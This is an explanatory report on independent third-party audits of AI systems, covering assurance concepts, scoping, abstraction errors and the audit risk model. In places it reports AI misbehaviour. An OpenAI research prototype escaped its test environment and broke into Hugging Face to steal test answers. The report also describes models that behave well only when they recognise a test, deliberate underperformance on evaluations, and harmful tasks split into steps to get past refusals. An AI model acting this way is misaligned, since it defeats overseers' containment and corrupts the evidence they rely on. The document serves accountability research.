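# Independent audits of AI systems and the role of audit committees

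## What is an independent audit of an AI system?

An independent audit of an AI system, also called a third-party audit, is a systematic examination by an outsider with no stake in the result. The auditor checks whether claims about the system are true, or whether it meets written criteria, and reports a conclusion that other people can rely on. An audit may cover one product, such as a program that ranks job applicants, or the whole company behind it, including its security and how its managers decide what to release. Most of the vocabulary comes from accountancy, but AI auditing is far younger, and Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, found no consensus on how auditors should proceed. They noted that people use the word "audit" for work as different as a journalist's tests of a public website and a formal engagement with access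 to a company's systems.

A company might say that its chatbot refers users in crisis to help. The chatbot is a conversational system, meaning a language model and the instructions, filters, memory and tools around it. A school that wants to offer the chatbot to pupils would want to know whether the claim is true, but it has almost no way to find out. Its staff can try a few messages, but they cannot see how the chatbot behaves across millions of conversations. An auditor with access to the company's records and employees could check the claim for the school.

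### The parties and the parts

ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, describes three parties to an "assurance engagement", the accountants' general term for work that gives readers more confidence in a piece of information. The responsible party answers for the thing being examined, the practitioner examines it, and the users rely on the result. In AI auditing, the responsible party is usually called the auditee, and the practitioner is the auditor. For the chatbot, the company is the auditee, and the users of the report might include the school, an insurer and a regulator. If nobody outside the company will rely on the findings, the work is closer to consultancy. The definition in the Australian standard on such engagements requires the conclusion to serve users "other than the responsible party" (APESB, *Extract of Standard on Assurance Engagements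 ASAE 3000*, 2014).

An audit also has four parts: the claims or criteria, the evidence, the conclusion and the report. The company's claim is too vague to audit because it leaves open what counts as a crisis, what counts as help and how often the chatbot may fail. Lam and colleagues require criteria that an auditor can observe or verify, so that the evidence supports an unambiguous opinion on each. A usable criterion might be that when a user in a test conversation expresses suicidal intent, the chatbot gives a working crisis line for that user's country in at least 99 out of 100 cases. The auditor could gather evidence by holding the test conversations, reading a sample of real ones, and interviewing the staff who update the list of crisis lines.

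Lam and colleagues, most of whom worked for the audit firm BABL AI, describe two ways of getting the evidence. In a direct assessment, the auditor runs the tests. In an indirect verification, the company runs them, and the auditor judges from its documents whether it ran them well. They prefer indirect verification, partly because it saves work where a company already has an internal audit team, and partly because an auditor who has run the tests is badly placed to judge them. They concede that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to be able to define their own measures, not just validate the company's. That seems the safer rule for the crisis claim, since a company that chooses its own test messages can choose easy ones.

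In the conclusion, the auditor states whether the chatbot meets the criterion and with how much confidence. Accountants call the lower level of confidence "limited assurance" and the higher level "reasonable assurance". The report presents this conclusion, and Brundage and colleagues recommend that it also state the scope of the audit, the level of assurance, the reasoning, the recommendations and the conditions under which the conclusion holds. Those conditions matter more for AI than for annual accounts. If the company replaces the chatbot's underlying model a month later, the finding about crisis referrals may no longer be true.

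### First-, second- and third-party assessment

A first-party assessment is one that a company makes of its own product. Sources differ on what "second-party" and "third-party" mean. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) follows a convention in which a second-party audit is done by a contractual counterparty, such as a hospital group that tests the chatbot before buying it, or by someone the counterparty hires. A third-party audit is done by an ostensibly independent body that becomes involved specifically to audit. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) counts any contractor to the developer, including the big accounting firms, as a second party, and only an organisation with no contract as a third party. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls an auditor under contract to the company "external" and one whom the company has not hired "third-party".

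A consultant whom the chatbot's maker pays to check the crisis claim could be called a third-party, second-party or external auditor, because papers define these terms differently. Lam and colleagues avoid this problem by counting an auditor as independent if the auditor has no contract with the auditee, or if the auditee pays for the audit but rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest are in place. Financial audits work the second way. Under this definition, the label "third-party" on a report's cover is little evidence of independence unless the reader knows what the safeguards were.

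### Audits and their neighbours

An evaluation is any measurement of what a model or system does. For example, someone might simulate a thousand conversations with distressed users and find that the chatbot mentions a crisis line in 93% of them. An audit may use this figure as evidence, but one cannot tell from the figure alone whether 93% is good enough or whether the simulated users resembled real ones.

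Verification means confirming one specific claim. If a company announces a test result of 97%, a verifier would obtain the test records and recalculate the figure. Brundage and colleagues treat an audit as a structured examination that draws on both verification and evaluation.

In red-teaming, testers try to make the system fail. They might write in slang, hide the crisis inside a request for fiction, or bring it up only after two hours of small talk. The method resembles penetration testing of computer networks. Brundage and colleagues describe penetration testers as searching creatively and combining small weaknesses instead of working through a list. Red-teaming is good at finding failures but poor at establishing how common they are. If a red team finds no failures, the system may be sound, or the testers may not have been skilled enough to find them.

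Certification means issuing a certificate that someone or something meets stated requirements, often after an audit. A management-system certificate confirms that an organisation has the required processes, such as having a named person review complaints about a model's replies to users in crisis. It does not cover how a particular model replies.

Lam and colleagues also distinguish audits from impact assessments. An impact assessment produces an open-ended list of risks and their priorities, whereas an audit must end in a finding such as pass or fail.

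A government inspector has legal powers to demand the chatbot's records and, depending on the law, to fine the company or order a change. Inspections and audits overlap in method. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2021), a British research body, treats a technical audit as one component of a regulator's inspection of an online platform. Officials can also miss problems. Raji and colleagues point out that the US standards institute NIST did not measure demographic differences in its regular tests of face recognition until 2019, so for years it overlooked that the technology could misidentify Asian and African American people up to 100 times more often than white men. Brundage and colleagues propose that private bodies audit leading AI developers while governments set minimum rules and punish negligent auditors. They argue that most governments struggle to hire enough specialists and keep up with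 the technology.

### How the idea developed

Financial auditors had to examine computer systems long before anyone audited AI. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) recounts that when companies began to automate their books in the 1950s, auditors kept using manual procedures and worked "around the computer". In the 1970s, the Equity Funding Corporation scandal and a new US law on corrupt practices pushed companies to build controls into their accounting systems, and auditors then had to examine the systems themselves.

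AI auditing also draws on social science. In the 1970s economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development devised the "audit study", a field experiment to detect racial discrimination in housing. Researchers later sent employers nearly identical résumés under different names, such as Emily and Lakisha, and compared the replies. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, proposed testing online platforms in a similar way. They compared five designs: reading the code, surveying users, sending automated queries, creating fake accounts, and recruiting large numbers of people as testers. They favoured recruited testers, in part because American computer-crime law made automated queries and fake accounts legally risky. They also expected platforms to resist. This kind of audit differs greatly from a financial audit because the target has not consented, the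 researcher sees only what a user sees, and there may be no agreed criteria.

The best-known test of this type came four years later, when *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) examined three commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Existing benchmark collections consisted overwhelmingly of lighter-skinned faces, so Buolamwini and Gebru assembled a balanced one. The highest error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested the same vendors, IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, and found that all three had released new versions within seven months and narrowed the gaps. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named, still misclassified 31.37% and 22.50% of darker-skinned women. With five companies and no random assignment, the comparison cannot prove that publicity caused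 the improvements, but the timing makes it likely. Both Lam and colleagues and Raji and colleagues note that testing a system without access to its inside does not conventionally count as an audit.

A weakness of outside audits is that they usually happen after a product has reached the public. Raji and colleagues, most of them at Google, therefore proposed in 2020 a five-stage internal audit before release. Auditors scope the product by asking what it is for and whom it might harm, map the people and components involved, collect artifacts (the documents engineers should have kept), test the system, and reflect on the results before launch. Raji and colleagues illustrated the early stages with two invented products, a photo booth triggered by a smile and a tool that screens for child abuse, whose wrong answers could break up a family or leave a child in danger. Employees can see training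 data and intermediate models that outsiders cannot, but they have a conflict of interest because they answer to the company. In the 2022 paper, Raji and colleagues gave the example of Google's dismissal of researchers on its internal AI team, whom it had blocked from publishing criticism of large language models.

*Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits* (Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues, 2021) proposes that outside auditors examine AI systems that can kill, such as self-driving cars and medical devices. It calls for a risk assessment before a system goes into use, an audit trail that records what the system did, as an aircraft's flight recorder does, and adherence to the laws of each place where the system operates. Auditors would apply yes-or-no rules and keep company secrets, while insurers, courts and government agencies would press companies to comply. The scheme is called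 "Independent Audit of AI Systems". ForHumanity, a non-profit whose executive director, Ryan Carrier, co-wrote the paper, uses the same name for its own programme of audit criteria.

Under the 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues, auditors would verify the safety and security claims of frontier developers, the companies that build general-purpose AI at or near the best current performance. They would also compare these companies' practices with relevant standards, using "deep, secure access to non-public information". They would examine the company as a whole, including models that it uses only internally. According to the proposal, auditing in this full sense did not yet exist as of December 2025. Most outside evaluators had the same access as an ordinary customer, and their assessments were one-off. One of the closest things to an audit was a review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates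 AI models, of a report by the developer Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its own model. The proposal comes from advocates of such audits. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage introduces the institute that he co-founded to promote them, and its donors include an AI insurance business and current and former employees of frontier developers.

### Why publication alone is not enough

Requiring companies to publish everything would be a simpler remedy. American regulators tried a version of this in 1984, after American Airlines had been favouring its own flights in SABRE, the reservation system it supplied to travel agents. The Civil Aeronautics Board ordered operators of such systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked. Sandvig and colleagues, who describe the case, doubted that disclosure would work as well for modern platforms. Reddit had published most of its ranking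 code, but expert programmers still disagreed in public about what the code did, and Reddit kept one part secret because spammers would have exploited it.

The argument for auditing frontier developers rests on the same two difficulties. Some information is secret for good reason, and some can be understood only by experts. Brundage and colleagues observe that companies already withhold details of how their models might assist a chemical or biological attack, because publishing them could help an attacker. What companies do publish rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether someone softened or left out a bad result. Likewise, the best evidence on the chatbot's crisis referrals is in the conversations of people who were in crisis, which a company should not publish. An auditor bound by confidentiality can read those conversations and publish only the finding.

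Readers of an audit must trust the auditor. Lam and colleagues describe this problem using the accounting scholar Michael Power's phrase "regress of mistrust", in which doubt moves from the company to its auditor, who then needs auditing too. In financial auditing, public bodies in the United States and Britain provide that second layer by overseeing the audit firms. But neither the results nor the procedures of most AI audits are published, often because the client's contract forbids it. Auditing should therefore be added to transparency, since the school can't rely on an audit that stays wholly secret.

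### Credit that a system has not earned

Even a skilled and honest auditor may have to work with weak criteria. Suppose the only criterion for the chatbot were that it show a helpline number whenever a message contains the word "suicide". The chatbot could meet this criterion every time and still miss the user who writes that everyone would be better off without him. The company could then advertise the product as independently audited, and the school would probably take that to mean more than it does. Brundage and colleagues note a similar "expectations gap" in financial auditing, where the public has long thought that an audit rules out fraud, although auditors have a more modest task.

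A company's claim about an audit can be correct in every detail and still make the company look better than it deserves. Raji and colleagues saw this danger in corporate certificates for environmental and social conduct, where standards can be so vague that the certificate becomes "cheap talk". Their AI example is Clearview, a face-recognition company that claimed perfect accuracy across all demographic groups under a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. The legal actions against Clearview concerned how it had gathered its photographs of faces, which the accuracy claim did not address.

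The yes-or-no rules that Falco and colleagues favour make results easy to compare and enforce, but whoever writes them may be tempted to choose what is easy to check. This is a good reason to require that an audit's criteria be standard and public, which is the first condition Lam and colleagues set. If a school can read the rule about the word "suicide", it can see for itself that passing the audit means little.

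## How is the scope of an AI audit decided?

The scope of an audit states what the auditor will examine, against which criteria and over what period. An auditor can examine everything in the scope carefully and still miss the problem the reader cares about. For example, if the scope for the crisis chatbot covers only the underlying language model, the auditor will not notice that the company has switched off the filter that detects distressed messages.

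The auditor and the client have to decide whose question the audit will answer, which claims or criteria apply, what unit to examine, which risks to cover, which versions to test, what period to look at, and which changes would mean the conclusion no longer holds. It helps to decide these in that order, since the right choice of risks depends on who is asking.

### The question and the criteria

People want to learn different things from an AI audit. A school wants to know whether a company's chatbot helps pupils in crisis. An insurer wants to know how often the company might have to pay for a failure, and a rival developer might want proof that the company is keeping a shared safety promise. Brundage and colleagues doubt that one kind of audit can serve all of them, because a customer mainly needs less uncertainty, while a suspicious rival needs evidence that would hold up even if the company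 were trying to cheat.

The question also determines whether the auditor needs fixed criteria. In *Auditing large language models*, Mökander and colleagues (2023) distinguish compliance audits, which compare a system or company with a preset standard, from risk audits, in which the auditor asks open-ended questions about what could go wrong. They argue that compliance audits alone cannot give enough assurance about language models, because standards lag behind the technology and one model has many uses. A risk audit can find harms that no rule covers, but it may not produce a clear pass or fail, and Lam and colleagues would probably call much of it an impact assessment.

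Many developers publish a safety framework, a document that explains how they assess and limit severe risks. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of review. A compliance review checks whether the company followed its framework, so a company with a weak framework can pass easily. An adequacy review checks whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough.

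These frameworks' criteria also measure risk less directly than those in older industries. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, give the example of American aviation, where the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which require the company to add safeguards once a model can do some dangerous task. Capability is only a proxy for harm, which also depends on who is trying to misuse the model and what obstacles they face. Some developers judge a new model by the risk it adds to a baseline, such as their previous model or a competitor's, so total risk could rise steadily even if every release passes.

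### The unit and the risks

Mökander and colleagues divide audits into three layers. A governance audit examines the company that builds a model, including its procedures, its incentives and who is responsible for what. The auditor also compiles records of how the company developed the model.

A model audit takes place after the initial training and before anyone adapts the model to a product. Since the model has no single purpose at that stage, auditors look at characteristics that will carry over into products. Mökander and colleagues suggest performance, robustness to unexpected inputs, resistance to attempts to extract training data, and truthfulness. These are hard to measure in general. One test of truthfulness has 817 questions in 38 subject areas, but a model that scores well may still be untruthful in a specialised field.

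An application audit examines a product built on the model. The auditor checks that the product's purpose is lawful and fits the model's intended uses, then looks at its effects on people before and after launch.

The audit of each layer is meant to inform the others. Suppose a model audit finds that the model often misreads teenage slang. The application auditor of a chatbot built on that model would check whether the chatbot's maker had allowed for this weakness. Records from the chatbot would go back to the model's developer, and the governance auditor would check that the developer had a process for acting on them. Different firms could audit different layers, since each layer requires different skills. Mökander and colleagues would require governance and model audits for companies that develop language models, and would use application audits more selectively.

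*A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar, 2024) extends the scheme to systems that produce images, audio and code. It argues that auditing only the products people use is not enough, because some risks are easier to deal with earlier. If a developer gathered its training data carelessly, the makers of the many products built on its system cannot each fix the problem.

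Brundage and colleagues start with the whole company. They want a lead auditor to combine three "lenses": models and systems, computing hardware, and governance. Mökander and colleagues' scheme has no separate layer for hardware, but Brundage and colleagues include it because records of how a company uses its chips could reveal a large training run or an internal system that it has not announced.

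They would look for four kinds of risk:

- intentional misuse, such as a criminal using a model to plan a cyberattack;
- unintended behaviour, such as a model permanently deleting important files;
- failures of information security, such as the theft of a model or of customers' data;
- "emergent social phenomena", such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or the encouragement of self-harm.

Brundage and colleagues compared this list with the latest 300 entries in a public database of AI incidents. The list covered all of them except those that did not involve frontier AI or did not cause very significant harm. It leaves out slow changes across society, such as people losing skills that they hand over to AI. Of the four kinds of risk, the social risks are the easiest to overlook during scoping. In their January 2026 comparison of policies and laws, company policies covered these risks only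 in part, and the new frontier AI laws in California and New York did not cover them at all. An auditor who took the criteria straight from those laws would leave out the school's main worry.

Mökander and colleagues' proposal follows a model into products that other companies make, while Brundage and colleagues' proposal covers everything that one developer does and excludes companies that only deploy someone else's model. If the school's chatbot runs on another company's model, the school needs parts of both audits, and deciding where one ends and the other begins would be awkward. Ziosi and colleagues found little guidance on setting boundaries for systems with parts from several vendors, and no standard way to list which parts depend on which.

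### Four abstraction errors

An auditor can accurately assess the part they examined and still give readers the wrong idea of the whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error" and describe four forms of it.

"Portfolio blindness" means auditing the most visible or best-behaved product and treating it as typical. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has …*). According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release was mainly responsible. CyberScoop quotes the report as finding that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under the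 settings and instructions that ChatGPT uses. An auditor who tested only ChatGPT could therefore have correctly reported a low rate of this behavior without telling readers anything about the prototype.

"Configuration drift" occurs when a company changes the settings around a model after the audit. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a help page for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, explains that automated classifiers send high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at cyber tasks, and that OpenAI is still refining the classifiers. If OpenAI made them less sensitive after an auditor had measured how often the service helped with attacks, more high-risk requests would reach GPT-5.3-Codex. The auditor's figure would then be out of date even though neither model had changed.

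Parts that seem safe separately can also be unsafe together. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) gives the example of the Boeing 737 MAX 8. One of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and another in 2019, killing 346 people in total. Nobody had adequately reviewed how the updated control software fitted into the aircraft, and the pilots had no training in countering the errors it could cause. Similarly, a language model may refuse a harmful request in a chat but help with the same task when another program splits it into small steps and gives the model tools to carry them out.

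A "boundary mismatch" occurs when a company secures its product but protects its internal systems poorly. For example, it may guard its public service with logins and abuse monitoring but keep the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, on a less secure server. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without those safeguards. Brundage and colleagues know of at least two frontier developers that have lost research secrets to theft, and think there are probably more.

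The Hugging Face incident also involved weak internal boundaries, but there the models got out, rather than a thief getting in. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that in late May an internal team saw models reaching the open internet from their test environment, and that the evaluation continued despite an alert in June. When OpenAI later ran its automatic review system on records of the incident, the system flagged many of the dangerous actions.

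### Auditing how the parts fit together

Aerospace companies have audited the connections between components since the 1960s. Davis and colleagues looked for similar audits of AI. In November 2024, they searched six databases, which produced 4,182 documents, and added 77 from their own collection. After removing duplicates and retracted papers, they screened titles and abstracts, then read the promising papers in full. They kept the 58 that dealt with an audit of an AI system and examined connections beyond the model itself.

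Of the 58 papers, 38 (65.5%) only proposed or conceptualised an audit. Only 26 used the word "auditor", and the other 32 named no auditor role. Some papers also confused systems with models. One claimed to audit systems that classify skin cancers but measured only the accuracy of the models. General-purpose, generative and multimodal systems together accounted for 29.3% of the papers.

The review probably understates what companies do in practice, because it covered only documents in English, drew mainly on academic databases and left out the main technical standards. It also misses anything published after the search. Even so, an auditor who wants to examine a whole AI system has few tested methods to use.

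### Versions, period and expiry

A scope should name the model version, the instructions and filters around it, the tools it can use and how people reach it, because "the chatbot" is too vague a description of what the auditor tested. The auditor then has to confirm that the system tested is the one the public gets.

The period an audit covers depends on the question it is meant to answer. An auditor needs records from the months before a launch to check whether the company obeyed its own rules, but needs current tests to check whether the product is safe now, and the results of those tests go out of date quickly. Mökander and colleagues call a one-off or occasional examination a snapshot, and argue that audits of language models must include some continuous monitoring after release.

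Brundage and colleagues would match how often something is reviewed to how quickly it changes. Governance, safety culture and incident response change slowly, so an auditor might examine them in depth once or twice a year. A training run, a new release or a serious incident would trigger its own review. Software would continuously monitor settings, user behaviour and the public service's responses. For the chatbot, auditors might review how staff handle complaints once a year and run a new round of crisis conversations whenever the underlying model changes, while software sends an alert whenever someone alters a filter. A slow-changing control may still need frequent checks if its failure would be disastrous.

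Homewood and colleagues suggest a review of framework compliance every 12 months in both their more ambitious and their comprehensive options. For a developer that releases several models a year, an annual review would reach some of them long after launch.

A conclusion also needs validity conditions, which are the facts that must stay true for it to hold. Under the proposal by Brundage and colleagues, a material change to the model, its safeguards or its deployment would automatically flag or downgrade the certificate until an auditor had reviewed it. Aviation has a similar rule: an organisation must apply to amend its certificate if changes mean it no longer meets the requirements. But AI companies update their systems far more often than aircraft makers do, and nobody has agreed on what counts as material. If every small edit suspends a certificate, readers will soon ignore the warnings.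 Until there is a common rule, each audit's scope has to list the changes that would trigger a review.

### A worked example

An audit's scope may have to settle what a developer's own safety framework requires, as a dispute in February 2026 shows. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required for models with high cyber risk. The safeguards are supposed to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI denied any violation, saying that the framework required them only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that this model had not shown it. The company conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had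 only proxies for such autonomy, not a definitive test.

The scope below is for an invented developer that has a similar framework and has just released a coding model, Coder 4. It follows an option Homewood and colleagues describe, in which the reviewer turns the framework into a list of specific controls and checks each one.

| Decision | Scope of the audit |
|---|---|
| Question and readers | Did the developer follow its safety framework for the release of Coder 4? The board will receive the full report, and customers and the public a summary. |
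| Criteria | The framework as it stood when staff first used Coder 4. Controls include: the developer finished the required tests before release; the responsible executive approved the release; each required safeguard worked. If a clause has two reasonable readings, the auditor will report a result for each. |
| Unit | Coder 4 as customers use it, with its instructions, filters and tools; the copies that staff use; and the decision to release it. |
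| Risks | All those in the framework: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control over the model. |
| Versions | The released version and every earlier version that the developer tested to reach its risk rating. The auditor will check for differences that could affect the rating. |
| Period | From the first internal use of Coder 4 until 30 days after release. |
| Evidence | Test records, safeguard logs, minutes and messages about the release, and interviews with the people who tested and approved the model. |
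| Exclusions | Other models, data-centre security, and whether the framework is strict enough. The client asked only about compliance for this release. |
| Lapse | Conclusions about the current product lapse if the developer changes the model, weakens a safeguard or gives the model a tool that lets it act with less supervision. Findings about the release decision stand unless new evidence emerges. |

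A narrower audit might check only whether the published test results for Coder 4 are accurate. The auditor could recalculate every figure and find no mistakes even if the developer had tested an earlier version, left a required safeguard switched off, let staff use the model for weeks without protection, or decided what an ambiguous clause meant only after seeing the results. Homewood and colleagues describe a "minimalist" review that relies on documents such as public statements and organisation charts. A reviewer with only those documents would learn who was supposed to approve the release, but not whether that person had seen the test results.

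The fuller scope also has a large gap, because it excludes unreleased models like the prototype in the Hugging Face incident. The Next Web reports that European reporting rules may not cover that prototype either. After the incident, several safety experts told Nolan that the models appeared to have reached the "critical" level in OpenAI's framework, at which the company had promised to halt further development. OpenAI did not directly say whether they had, but said it was conducting a review with outside advisers. An auditor who looks only at released models might never ask whether an unreleased one had reached that level.

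### The case for narrow audits

A narrow audit costs less, so a company can afford to repeat it for each new version. A broad audit has higher fees and takes more of the time of managers, lawyers and engineers, and Homewood and colleagues warn that smaller developers may not be able to bear this. It also gives outsiders access to more confidential information. The same paper cites a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties of various kinds at public companies between 2000 and 2020.

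Narrow findings are also easier to reproduce and to contest. If an auditor reports that the chatbot gave a crisis line in 93 of 100 test conversations, the company can rerun the conversations and challenge any that the auditor marked wrongly. A finding that the company has a poor safety culture is much harder to challenge because it rests on interviews and judgement. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that auditors still lack a standard method for combining evidence on systems, hardware and governance into a single assessment of a company's risk.

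The history of face analysis supports the narrow approach. Buolamwini and Gebru tested only one function, but their test exposed a weakness in how the companies were run. Mökander and colleagues see the companies' quick improvement afterwards as a sign that they had managed the risk badly.

Brundage and colleagues reply that a narrow scope can let a company technically keep a promise while defeating its purpose. The danger is greatest when the company chooses the scope and then advertises the result as if it covered everything. Honestly stating what the audit excluded reduces this danger. Davis and colleagues cite an audit of the hiring platform Pymetrics. The auditors covered only one product because they could not get access to others, and they stressed the importance of "understanding what we were not auditing". Brundage and colleagues also accept that individual audits may focus on one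 area, as long as other audits cover the rest.

The school would probably benefit more from a narrow audit of crisis referrals, repeated whenever the model or its filters change, than from a broad annual audit of the company. Product audits would not have been enough for the prototype that broke into Hugging Face, however many were done.

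## How much confidence can an audit give?

An auditor who spends three months testing a chatbot and reading its logs can justify much more confidence than one who spends a week interviewing staff, even if both audit the same chatbot against the same criterion. Accountants have standard terms for these different levels of confidence. For AI, Brundage and colleagues have proposed a four-level scale called AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

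### Limited and reasonable assurance

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes standards for accountants around the world. Its *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) is the general standard for checking anything other than past financial results, such as a sustainability report or compliance with a law. It defines two levels of assurance in terms of "engagement risk", the risk that an auditor endorses a claim that is wrong by enough to matter to the people relying on it. For reasonable assurance, the auditor must reduce this risk to an "acceptably low level". For limited assurance, the auditor may accept a higher risk, but the work must still increase readers' confidence by an amount that is "clearly more than inconsequential".

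Readers can tell the level of assurance from the wording of the conclusion. A reasonable assurance conclusion is positive: "In our opinion, the entity has complied, in all material respects", with the law in question. A limited assurance conclusion is a double negative: "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that the company has not complied. Because an auditor who had checked little could truthfully write the second sentence, a limited assurance report must summarise the work done and warn that the assurance is "substantially lower" than in a reasonable assurance engagement.

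Auditors also do less work for limited assurance. They may examine fewer items, rely more on what staff tell them, and do little or no testing of the company's controls. In the chatbot audit, this might mean asking employees how they keep the list of crisis lines up to date. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would probably also phone a sample of the numbers.

Limited assurance can range from slightly useful to just short of reasonable assurance. Even reasonable assurance is less than certainty, because auditors test samples and most of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. Under ISAE 3000, criteria that are unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance.

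### When the auditor cannot see the evidence

Suppose the chatbot's maker refuses to let the auditor read any real conversations. The auditor may be able to get enough evidence in another way, for example by holding test conversations. If not, there is a "scope limitation", and the IAASB gives the auditor three options:

- a qualified conclusion, often called a qualified opinion, which endorses the claim "except for" whatever the missing evidence might affect;
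- a disclaimer, in which the auditor declines to give any conclusion because the gap could affect the whole claim;
- withdrawal from the engagement, where the law allows it.

If the company withheld only its Spanish-language conversations, a qualified conclusion might be enough. If it withheld all its records and the auditor could not confirm that the test version matched the public one, a disclaimer would be more appropriate. An adverse conclusion is for cases where the auditor has the evidence and it shows that the claim is wrong in a way that affects the whole.

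A disclaimer may suit a company that has something to hide, because "the auditor could not tell" sounds better than "the chatbot failed". Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without a good reason, which means treating the refusal as a sign that the evidence was unfavourable. This goes further than ISAE 3000's three options. It could also be unfair to a company that withheld conversations because privacy law required it to, so Brundage and colleagues would let an arbitrator settle disputes.

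### The audit risk model

Financial auditors use a simple formula to think about how much testing they need to do:

**audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk**

Inherent risk is the chance that a claim would be materially wrong if the company had no controls. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls would fail to prevent or correct such an error. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor would miss it too. The auditor directly influences only detection risk.

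Suppose the chatbot's auditor will accept an audit risk of 5% and estimates inherent risk at 0.5 and control risk at 0.4. (These figures are invented.) Detection risk can then be at most 0.05 ÷ (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.25, so the auditor needs tests that would catch at least three-quarters of the remaining errors.

Among 100 companies like this one, 50 would start with a serious error, and 20 would still have it after their own checks. The auditor would catch 15 of those 20 errors and miss five. If the auditor never raised a false alarm, 85 companies would receive a clean report, and five of those reports, or about 6%, would be wrong.

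The more an auditor trusts the company's controls, the less testing the formula requires. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a sampling standard from the US regulator of audit firms, divides detection risk into the risk that detailed tests miss an error and the risk that the auditor's other procedures miss it. Its table shows how much trust in the controls and other procedures matters when audit risk is 5% and inherent risk is at its maximum of 1. If the auditor can't rely at all on the controls or the other procedures, the detailed tests can have at most a 5% chance of missing an error. If the controls stop half of all errors and the other procedures miss 30% of the rest, the limit rises to 33%.

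The PCAOB warns that the formula leaves out some factors, and the IAASB regards these risks as matters of judgement that nobody can measure precisely. AI makes the judgement harder for at least three reasons.

First, auditors have little history to learn from. An auditor who had examined hundreds of crisis chatbots could estimate how often the makers' checks fail, but nobody has that record, so auditors have to guess. If control risk in the example were really 0.8, audit risk would double to 10%, and one in seven clean reports would be wrong.

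Second, the company and the auditor may miss the same errors. The multiplication works only if detection risk means the chance that the auditor misses an error the company's checks have already missed. An auditor who reruns the company's tests will probably miss nearly all of these errors, so all 20 faulty companies in the example could receive clean reports. Even if the company and the auditor write their tests separately, a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could pass both sets.

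Third, the auditor may be testing the wrong thing. The PCAOB points out that an auditor cannot find items missing from a company's books by sampling the items that are in them. Similarly, testing every model on a developer's list will not uncover a model the developer left off. More test conversations would reduce sampling error, but they would not reveal the omitted model.

The formula is still useful for finding weak assumptions. If an auditor needs a control risk of 0.4 to reach the target, readers can ask what evidence supports that number.

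### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues define their levels by how long the auditors work, what they can see and which kinds of error or deception they could rule out. The costs and dates below are their estimates from January 2026, and they describe the costs as loose and very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
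| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

**AAL-1** covers one system. The auditors send it requests as a customer would, but with some extra privileges, such as comparing several versions, reading the model's written reasoning and switching safety filters on and off. They run their own tests for dangerous abilities and do some red-teaming. They learn about the company mostly from an organisation chart, formal statements and a few interviews.

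Auditors could find that a model writes working attack code under standard tests, or that a safeguard plainly fails. They would probably miss an ability that only a sophisticated tester can draw out, a policy that staff ignore in practice, and anything the company deliberately hides. In the example conclusion, the auditors found no evidence during three weeks of testing that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. This conclusion resembles accountants' limited assurance because it reports what the auditors did not find.

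In an **AAL-2** audit, the auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves over several months. They can see some of the system's internal information (grey-box access) and remove all its safeguards. They read samples of training logs, records of past incidents and the company's safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe. They rerun some of the company's tests, look for signs that a model is deliberately performing badly on them, and check that the model they examined is the one in public use. They interview staff from several departments to learn how the company really makes decisions.

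At this level, auditors could detect negligence, cherry-picked test results, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas they examined. They could still miss secret training runs, sophisticated fraud, and problems in other areas. They might report, for example, that they reproduced the company's internal capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure for this launch. The audit of the invented Coder 4 would need roughly this kind of evidence.

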